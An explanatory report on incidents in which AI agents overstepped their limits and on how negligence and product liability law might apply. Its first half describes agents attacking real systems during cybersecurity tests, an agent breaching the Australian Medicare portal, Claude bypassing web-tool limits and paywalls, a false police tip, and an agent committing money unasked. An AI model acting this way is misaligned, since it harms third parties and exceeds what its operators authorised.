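Autonomy contributed to the incidents, because the models worked for 10 to 34 hours without human involvement. Complexity also contributed, because the outcome depended on the model, the partner's setup and the outside systems the model could reach. But there was also an ordinary human mistake, which was that the tests were not cut off from the internet as planned. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if they had been.

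The company searched about 141,000 test records and reported three incidents on July 30. It found the fourth in August, while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. That incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Explaining the incidents took longer still. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later decided that it had relied too much on these statements. Researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it to.

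The reruns also showed that the original outcome was partly luck. An internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real, but in most reruns it continued. Someone who had read only the original record would have expected the model to be more cautious than it was.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to test newer models. In one of them, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the 30% figure to predict their behavior in real situations.

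### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*).

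OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the breach happened while the company was training and evaluating models internally, and calls it "a new kind of cyber incident". Whether it was new depends on how broadly one describes it. Four months earlier, Anthropic had published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) covered on February 11. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the report's findings that the model had sometimes sent unauthorised emails, taken risky actions without asking, and been aggressive in acquiring authentication tokens (digital keys to other systems).

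That report was a public warning that agents could exceed their permissions while trying to finish a task, though it concerned another company's model and did not predict an attack on a health website. The people who ran the Medicare website also had good reason to expect attempted break-ins, but they would have found it much harder to guess that one would come from an AI company's training exercise.

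Autonomy clearly contributed, since the agent entered the site without anyone's approval. Complexity did too, because the training exercise connected an experimental model to live websites whose owners did not know they were involved. Adaptability probably also contributed, since an agent that gave up whenever a website refused it access would not have got in.

*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August, about two months after they happened, and told the Medicare agency on September 10. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced them on September 23 and criticised OpenAI for relying on an email to a general government inbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that delays followed within the Australian government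 as well.

OpenAI found the breaches only because it had begun reviewing its records after another incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff.

### Forms, restrictions and a false tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, divides less serious cases into four groups. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was meant to require a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases caused minimal real-world harm.

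Anthropic wrote in the report that most of these cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The February report had already described similar behaviour in an earlier model, so the kind of problem was familiar, even if nobody had listed each workaround. Adaptability and autonomy both contributed, because the agent looked for another way when the first one failed and nobody had to approve what it found. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

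In a case that had little to do with persistence, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders on July 18, indicating that it might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police.

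The general course of this incident was fairly easy to foresee, because anyone who read the instruction carefully might have asked what would happen if a random page contained a form that people took seriously. Nobody could have predicted which page the model would land on. Autonomy mattered because no person looked at the form before the model submitted it, and complexity mattered because the model's environment included the whole open web.

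CBS News (2026) reports in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* that the police heard about the tip on October 7. That was 81 days after the model submitted it, although Anthropic may have discovered the tip sooner.

The incidents with the clearest dates compare as follows.

| Incident | Had someone named the kind of harm? | Had someone named the route? | Properties involved | Delay |
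|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests | Yes, in milder forms | No | Autonomy, complexity | About seven months to find the January incident |
| Medicare portal | Yes, if described broadly | Apparently not | Autonomy, complexity, probably adaptability | About two months until OpenAI knew, and almost three until the agency did |
| Police tip | Yes, if described broadly | Not the website, but the general route was easy to see | Autonomy, complexity | 81 days until the police knew |

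In each case, people had more warning of the kind of harm than of how it would happen. Because of the delays, the affected organisations also could not respond while the agents were still active.

It is harder to tell how much each property contributed. All the systems were agents, so there is no comparison with similar systems that were less autonomous or worked in simpler surroundings. The police tip might not have been sent if a person had approved each form. But a simple program that filled in forms on random websites could have caused the same trouble with very little adaptability and no language model.

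### Why incidents look obvious afterwards

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure historical conflict and asked them how likely each of several outcomes had been. He first told some groups which outcome had happened, but he named a different outcome to each group, so most of them could not have been told the real one. These groups rated the outcome they had been told as more likely than people who had been told nothing did, even when they tried to ignore what they knew.

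This bias could easily affect how we judge the police tip. It now seems natural to ask what would happen if a random page contained an important form, but the people who wrote the instruction may have had hundreds of other possibilities in mind. They could equally have worried that the model would post insults, order goods or crash a small website.

Warnings written before an incident, such as the February report, are useful evidence because the outcome can't have influenced them. But using them doesn't remove the bias completely, because the reader still decides which warnings match the incident. AI companies publish long lists of possible dangers, and almost any incident will resemble one of them if the danger is described broadly enough. Counting only the warnings that came true would make the companies look better at forecasting than they are.

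Companies also have a reason to describe an incident as new, because failing to prevent it is then easier to excuse. Anthropic's statement that its incidents were not new kinds of failure is more persuasive partly because it gives the company no such excuse.

A fairer test would record predictions in advance. In January, the clinic's software firm could list the ten harms it considers most likely that year and give each a probability. If it gave each one a 10% chance, about one should happen. In December, the firm would check how many had happened and add any harms it had not listed. After several years, it would know whether its probabilities were reliable and how often it was surprised. The developers in Lee and colleagues' study ranked their risks but made no forecasts that anyone could check this way.

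### Why published incidents cannot give a rate

Published incidents can't be used to calculate a dependable rate of harm, because they don't provide a reliable count of either the harmful events or the occasions on which they could have happened. OpenAI found the Australian breaches because another incident prompted it to look, and Anthropic's first search missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident. A company that searched less carefully would have fewer incidents to report without its agents being any safer.

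The second count is just as uncertain. The first three incidents in Anthropic's September study involved six test runs, and the fourth added one more. After finding it, the company widened its search to about 481 million records, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, and found no other incident as serious. Dividing these numbers gives very different results:

- six runs in 141,000 records is about one in 23,500;
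- seven runs in 481 million records is about one in 69 million.

Neither figure is wrong as arithmetic, but the second mostly reflects Anthropic's decision to include records in which such a breach was very unlikely.

A rate can be calculated when someone records every attempt at the same test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the intended limits and affected real people and organisations. This is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%, assuming the runs were independent.

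Even this rate applies only to the test's conditions. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, the task was to break into a simulated network, and the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally released models were switched off. The clinic's manager could not use the rate to estimate how often her purchasing agent will do something it shouldn't.

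## If an agent's actions cannot be predicted, can its harms still be foreseen?

If the clinic's purchasing agent hurt a patient, the software firm that built it might argue that nobody could have predicted what it did, so nobody could have foreseen the harm. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent was autonomous, adaptable and complex, so nobody could predict its actions.
2. Those actions caused the harm, so nobody could predict the route to it.
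3. If nobody could predict the route to a harm, nobody could foresee that kind of harm.
4. People have to take precautions only against kinds of harm that they could foresee.
5. So nobody failed to take reasonable care, and nobody has to pay the patient.

The first step is overstated, because people can predict much of what an agent does, but the firm only needs it to be true of the actions that led to the injury. The fourth step roughly matches negligence law. The third step is the weak one, because it generalizes from one chain of events to a whole type of damage.

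People can sometimes foresee the outcome of an agent's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. For example, the maker of a chess program cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could do that reliably would play as well as the program. Yet she can be almost certain that it will beat her, because she knows its goal and how well it plays.

Harm is usually a side effect of an agent's work towards its goal, so it is more like the pieces a chess program loses than the program's victory. The program gives up pieces whenever this improves its chances of winning. Its maker cannot predict which pieces it will lose, but she can be confident that it will lose some. Similarly, a user can expect an agent that looks for low prices to sometimes accept worse quality or slower delivery, without knowing which orders will be affected.

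However, nobody can list everything in a clinic the way the maker can list every piece on the board. A manager who had never heard of latex allergies could not have expected a reaction, however well she understood the agent's goal. The firm's argument could succeed for a harm like this if a reasonable firm would not have thought of it either, but the firm would have to show that with more than the agent's unpredictability.

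### How negligence works

A person who sues for negligence generally has to prove four things. Interface's brief on liability gives the example of a customer who falls through a cellar hatch that a café owner left open while restocking.

- **Duty:** the owner had to take reasonable care for customers' safety.
- **Breach:** leaving the hatch open fell short of that care.
- **Causation:** the customer would not have fallen if the owner had shut it.
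- **Foreseeability:** a fall is the kind of harm that a reasonable person would expect from an open hatch.

Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) that American courts consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause, rather than at a separate stage. Proximate cause is how closely the carelessness must be connected to the injury, and English lawyers usually discuss it as "remoteness".

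The reasonable person is more careful than the average one. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, notes that an average driver may occasionally text while driving, but a reasonable driver would not. Rane also describes *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, and he replied that he would chance it. Rane argues that erratic behaviour does not excuse a person from the reasonable person standard, and should not excuse an AI model or the people responsible for it.

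Courts decide whether someone was careless by weighing how likely and how serious the harm was against the precautions available. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A person is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

The formula helps show what is wrong with the firm's third step. Suppose there are 40 ways the agent might buy the wrong medicine and injure a patient. Each occurs once in 200,000 orders, and each injury costs £100,000. A pharmacist could check each order for £5 and catch nearly all the mistakes.

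- Considering one route, the expected loss is £100,000 ÷ 200,000 = £0.50 an order, so the check looks wasteful.
- Considering all 40 routes, it is 40 × £0.50 = £20 an order, so leaving out the check looks careless.

A firm that considered each route separately would reject the check 40 times and be wrong. It can avoid this mistake if it knows roughly how often wrong orders hurt people, even if it doesn't know every route. Courts seldom have such precise figures, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

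### The flaming rat

In the American case *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949), a young man died in an accident that would have been very hard to predict. He was cleaning coin-operated machines with petrol in a small room with an open-flame gas heater. A rat with petrol on its fur ran from one of the machines to the heater, caught fire and ran back under the machine, where the petrol vapour exploded.

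One worker's death can be accurately described as "death caused by a burning rat", which nobody could have foreseen, or as "an explosion caused by using petrol near a flame", which anyone could have foreseen. The Supreme Court of Mississippi upheld the verdict against his employer.

British judges took a similar approach in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers had left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords decided in his favour because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

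Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner*, the Court of Appeal described the harm more narrowly. Someone at a factory had knocked a lid into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash would have been foreseeable, but the lid reacted chemically and the liquid erupted a little later, burning a worker nearby. The court treated an eruption as different from a splash, and the employer did not have to pay. Both victims suffered burns from a known source of heat, so it is hard to state a rule for describing harm that explains both results.

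American law also allows narrow descriptions. Abungu quotes a common test for proximate cause, which asks whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". He adds that a claim can still fail if the chain of events was unexpected or the injured person was outside the area of foreseeable danger. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard knocked loose a passenger's package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring a woman some distance away. New York's highest court decided that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have expected the guard's action to endanger her.

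### The wrong strength of anaesthetic

Suppose the clinic lets its agent buy medicines. The clinic normally uses a 1% solution of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, but its supplier runs out. The agent compares prices per ampoule and orders a 2% solution from another supplier. A doctor draws up the usual 20 millilitres without noticing the label, so the patient receives 400 milligrams instead of 200 and has a seizure.

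| Description of the harm | Could a reasonable software firm have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| Something goes wrong with an order | Yes, but this gives the firm no idea what to do |
| A patient is injured because the agent buys the wrong medicine | Yes |
| A patient receives a double dose because the agent buys a different strength | Very probably, since people make this mistake too |
| The agent compares prices per ampoule after a shortage, and a doctor then misses the label | Probably not |

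Courts have no rule for choosing among the rows, but a sensible approach is to ask which description would have led somebody to take a useful precaution. The first is too vague, and the last is so detailed that a precaution against it would miss most similar accidents. Either of the two in the middle would have led somebody to check that the drug and its strength match what the clinic normally uses. The patient would have a good answer to the firm's argument, because nobody needed to predict the shortage or the price comparison to see that this check was worthwhile.

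The patient might still lose for other reasons. The firm could show that it had built the check and the clinic had switched it off. It could also blame the doctor, who would have prevented the injury by glancing at the label.

A claim over a different accident might fail on foreseeability itself. For example, the agent's repeated emails might lead the supplier's own agent to cancel another hospital's order, leaving a patient there untreated. The clinic's software firm might never have considered that patient, much as the railway guard had no reason to think of Mrs Palsgraf. Complexity helps the firm more here than in the lidocaine case, because the interaction between the two agents produced a new victim as well as a new route to harm.

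### When foreseeing an error is not enough

Some scholars think negligence law will often fail the victims of AI, and they don't all rely on the firm's weak third step. According to Reed and colleagues' summary, Andrew Selbst argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless the AI is explainable or transparent.

This argument is strongest for the people who use AI. Suppose a doctor knows that a diagnostic program is wrong in 2% of cases. She can foresee that it will make mistakes, but she cannot tell which of today's 50 diagnoses are wrong. Checking them all herself would leave her little reason to use the program. If she accepts them all, she will probably accept an error, though a court may still decide that she acted reasonably. To establish that the doctor was careless, the patient must therefore show both that she could foresee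 this kind of harm and that she could reasonably have done something about it.

The argument is weaker for developers, who can test a system thousands of times and redesign it. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that people can predict one another fairly well by instinct because they share biology and experience, but that the same instincts mislead them about AI. A system's developers could learn much more about its harmful behaviour, given time and money, but they currently have the least incentive to look. A harm's foreseeability would then depend partly on how hard the developer had tried to find it. If courts considered only what developers actually knew, they would reward developers for not testing.

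Rane would have courts start by presuming that AI behaves less predictably than people. A developer could rebut this by publishing its findings about the model's behaviour, or by showing that independent testers had tested it on a representative sample of real uses. For the lidocaine accident, the firm would need to show tests of medicine orders, and thousands of successful glove orders would not help it much.

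Reed and colleagues focus more on regulation than on lawsuits. Regulators expect a bank, for example, to identify its risks, control them and explain any failure. Knowing only that an agent "might harm customers" is not enough to do any of these. They cite Fraser and Suzor's view that an organisation should be accountable only if it has both knowledge and control, and argue that autonomous AI weakens both. They conclude that rules based on human foresight and control "may become increasingly unworkable".

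Reed and colleagues consider two ways to avoid this problem. Regulators could treat an agent like a human representative the firm appointed, or like a machine it chose to use. But they point out that responsibility for representatives and machines also depends on foreseeable risks and the precautions against them. They would keep the regulated firm mainly responsible and extend the rules to its suppliers. Their argument shows that a general warning is a poor basis for daily supervision, but not that an injured patient will lose in court, where a judge considers one accident and can ask whether a particular check was missing.

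### Can existing law cope?

Herbosch thinks existing law can largely handle the problems AI raises. He argues that the many scholars who treat AI as uniquely disruptive overlook how often courts have handled similar problems. For instance, courts have found ways to decide medical claims where nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered with proper treatment. He also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, a category that already exists in product liability law.

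According to Abungu, Herbosch maintains that a developer or user can be liable for negligence if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. The same distinction defeats the firm's third step. Herbosch accepts that the law needs some changes for very complex systems and for systems that largely benefit people other than those who pay for them. His approach would work well for the lidocaine accident, which closely resembles mistakes that human buyers make. It gives less guidance when lawyers disagree about what the category is.

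Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil, in a 2024 paper on catastrophic risk from AI, urges courts to read foreseeability broadly and hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unexpected. Weil accepts that foreseeability is very uncertain for some failures, such as complicated cases in which a system pursues the wrong aims. A narrow reading would let developers escape liability for these failures, which may be the most dangerous. A broad reading gives them a reason to guard against whole classes of accident.

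If the foreseeable harm is defined as broadly as "AI might cause injury", it covers every injury that AI causes, and foreseeability would exclude nothing. Breach would still limit liability, since the injured person must show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution.

Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that a general risk may be foreseeable to the developer, the deployer and the user alike. This helps to establish that each had some duty, but not how to divide the blame. Yao discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

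Anyone could have foreseen that an agent might overspend. Yao would use the record of the interaction to find where the agent went beyond the task its user had authorised. Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access, but it never asked him about a sponsorship. Yao would expect a well-designed agent to check its limits and confirm such a commitment first. This approach is more useful than asking whether overspending was foreseeable, although the wording of an instruction may leave its limits unclear.

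Yao also describes a Californian law, AB 316, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy alone as a complete defence. In a Californian court, the software firm could still argue that the injury was unforeseeable.

### Unpredictability as a choice

Abungu goes further and argues that a system's unpredictability should count against its developer. He starts from "abstraction", which means describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how the two are related. An engineer who designs a coffee machine, for example, treats water and beans as inputs and ignores where they come from. Engineers who build AI make similar choices about what to leave out. They choose large neural networks over simple decision trees, which people can read, because the networks perform better. They also often reward good results and let the system find its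 own methods instead of specifying its behaviour in detail. Abungu concludes that developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that they chose.

He considers three replies:

- Some unpredictability may be inherent in the technology. Abungu answers that developers could still reduce it by considering more than technical performance when they design a system.
- AI companies spend heavily on research into how their models work. He considers this mostly an attempt to repair problems caused by putting performance first.
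- The whole industry uses these methods, so they must be reasonable. He points out that courts have often found common industry practices careless.

His first answer is the least convincing. No readable decision tree could do everything the clinic's agent does, so the firm's choice may have been between an unpredictable agent and no agent. But the firm also chose to let the agent buy medicines, and to let it do so without a check on their strength. Abungu's argument is more persuasive about these choices than about the use of neural networks.

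Abungu's proposed reform concerns the first stage of a claim, when the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty. In most American states, judges consider foreseeability at this stage, and some examine the facts of the case in detail. Abungu imagines a hospital agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer might argue that the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. A judge who accepted this could dismiss the claim before a jury heard it.

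Abungu proposes that, at this stage, judges treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) as foreseeable. The developer could still argue before a jury that it took reasonable care, or that the specific harm was unforeseeable. The proposal excludes purely financial losses, so it would help the lidocaine patient but not a clinic that had overpaid for gloves.

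Abungu considers an objection from Esper and Keating that liability for truly unforeseeable injuries cannot make anyone more careful. He replies that his reform keeps foreseeability at the later stages, and that it could encourage general precautions such as more transparent designs. The first reply is stronger, because the reform mostly changes who hears the argument about foreseeability. The reform may make more developers pay for a trial they eventually win, a risk that Abungu's limits on the proposal reduce but do not remove.

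### Who could have prevented the harm?

Even if a court finds the harm foreseeable, it still has to decide who should have prevented it. Interface proposes to answer this by grading agents on five levels, according to how much control the user has:

| Level | What the agent does | Where liability mainly falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A few narrow tasks, with a lot of user oversight | The user |
| 3 | More advanced decisions, with the user still largely in charge | The user, though some may move to developers |
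| 4 | Broad goals, possibly with checks such as approval of payments | Increasingly the developers |
| 5 | Open-ended work with very little human involvement | Mostly the developers |

The boundary is unclear even within Interface's brief. In the summary, responsibility starts to shift at Level 3, while in the main text users remain in charge up to that level. Interface suggests holding all of an agent's developers jointly responsible, so that an injured person doesn't have to work out which of them made the mistake.

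This scheme is modelled on the British law that stops treating the person in a self-driving vehicle as its driver. Under a 2018 Act on civil claims, an insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If a similar scheme covered clinics' agents, the lidocaine patient could receive compensation while the insurer argued with the software firm about foreseeability.

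Interface accepts that the comparison with driving is imperfect. A car operates in a fairly limited environment, and a driver either controls the steering and brakes or doesn't. Interface does not specify what the equivalent controls would be for an agent. It also warns that users who expected no liability at Level 5 might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, so it would still require users to choose and supervise an agent with care.

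The scheme ranks agents mainly by autonomy, but its levels also take account of how many kinds of task an agent handles and which tools and environments it can reach, both of which contribute to complexity. The more basic objection that it largely sets aside adaptability and complexity is therefore not entirely fair. But considering an agent's tasks and access alongside control can give conflicting answers. The clinic's agent pays without approval, which suggests Level 4 or 5, but it does only one kind of work, which suggests a lower level.

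Adaptability has almost no effect on the level. An agent that clears its memory after each order and one that has built up a year of notes could both be at Level 4, although the firm could test the first much more reliably. The level also doesn't reflect how agents interact. If two companies' agents push prices up together, both developers may have been unable to prevent it, whatever their agents' levels.

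The levels could also put responsibility on someone who has only formal control. If the manager had to approve every order, the agent would drop to a lower level and she would bear more of the liability. But she might not know that the difference between 1% and 2% lidocaine matters, and people who approve many requests often miss dangerous ones. A better test would be whether she had the information and time to notice the mistake. Interface's position is compatible with this test, since it says developers should provide for cases where human oversight falls short.

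English law seems to be moving in a similar direction. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its final statement on liability for AI harms (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while operating autonomously.

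Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further along the supply chain. In the lidocaine case, the software firm that designed an agent to buy medicines would therefore be easier to sue than the AI company that trained the agent's language model. Professionals may be liable for using AI carelessly, or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have.

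Overall, the taskforce agrees with Herbosch that existing principles are sufficient, as Mills & Reeve explain in *FutureProof* (2026). Its final text also expands on non-delegable duties, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). These are duties that an organisation cannot escape by giving the work to someone else. If the clinic owed its patient such a duty, it could not avoid it by blaming the software firm. However, the statement is guidance and does not bind courts, as Stevens & Bolton note in *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

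### How people assign responsibility

Legal judgments about causes often rely on common sense, and American juries decide many questions of foreseeability. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested such common-sense judgments in five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which a person and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated both from 0 to 100 on questions such as how far each had caused the losses and could have foreseen them.

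The second experiment varied who made the decisions:

| Who decided what | Causation: person | Causation: AI | Foreseeability: person | Foreseeability: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person chose to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 81 | 52 |
| The person chose to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 42 | 69 |
| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 41 | 69 |

Participants shifted responsibility to the AI once it chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made it considerably more autonomous but changed their judgments little. For ordinary users, then, the important change may come when they let an agent decide how to do a task, as the clinic's manager did.

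Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money by hacking. Participants rated the person as the greater cause whether the person gave the order or carried it out. People may assume a human can refuse an instruction more easily than an AI can.

Another experiment included the developer in the story. In one version, the developer released the AI despite finding in testing that it could attack banks, and in the other it skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions, with no significant difference between the two. They also thought the developer could foresee the outcome better than the user who had ordered the hacking. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants may have meant a general awareness that the AI could attack banks rather than foresight of this particular attack. That would be the broad reading that Weil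 recommends.

Including the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. The ratings also depended on how the story described the AI. When Carro and Lagnado presented it as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's causation score fell from 51 to 25 in the version where the AI chose to hack, even though the user had done exactly the same thing. A lawyer for the clinic might therefore help her client by describing the agent's components in detail.

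The participants judged short fictional stories, without hearing evidence or a judge's instructions. The AI also deliberately did something illegal, so people might judge an honest mistake about lidocaine differently. The ratings of the AI's own foresight have no direct legal use, because nobody can sue an AI system. But a jury that saw the agent as the real cause might be slower to ask what its developer or user should have done.

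### Compensation without fault

Under strict liability, an injured person can receive compensation even if nobody was careless. Courts and lawmakers have traditionally used it for unusually dangerous activities and defective products. Interface suggests that Level 5 agents might be risky enough to justify strict liability. For the lidocaine patient, the main question would then be whether the firm's product was defective, rather than what the firm should have foreseen.

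The EU is about to apply this approach to AI more widely. Weightmans explain in *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* that the EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI and updates, as a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so an agent sold before then would generally fall under the older rules.

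A patient would still have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which could be difficult with a system that few people understand. The directive therefore allows courts to presume one or both in certain cases, unless the company proves otherwise, as Freshfields describes in *Changes on the horizon*. For example, courts can do this when technical complexity makes a claim extremely hard to prove and the patient shows that a defect or causal link was likely.

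Foresight still matters to some extent. Courts judge whether a product is defective partly by how people could reasonably be expected to use it. In many countries, a company can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is much narrower than the software firm's original argument, and it would not help the firm, because a test with two strengths of the same drug would have revealed the defect.

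The directive also covers only individuals, and only for injury and certain damage to their property or data, so the clinic could not use it to recover money that its agent wasted on overpriced gloves. The clinic would have to rely on its contract with the software firm or on another legal claim.

Britain's equivalent law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, also requires proof of a defect but not of fault. It predates AI agents, and how far it covers software is uncertain. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, is reviewing the rules, and its *Product liability* consultation is open until 14 January 2027. Until Parliament changes the law, a patient injured by the same agent might have to prove negligence in London, even if proving a defect would be enough in Paris.
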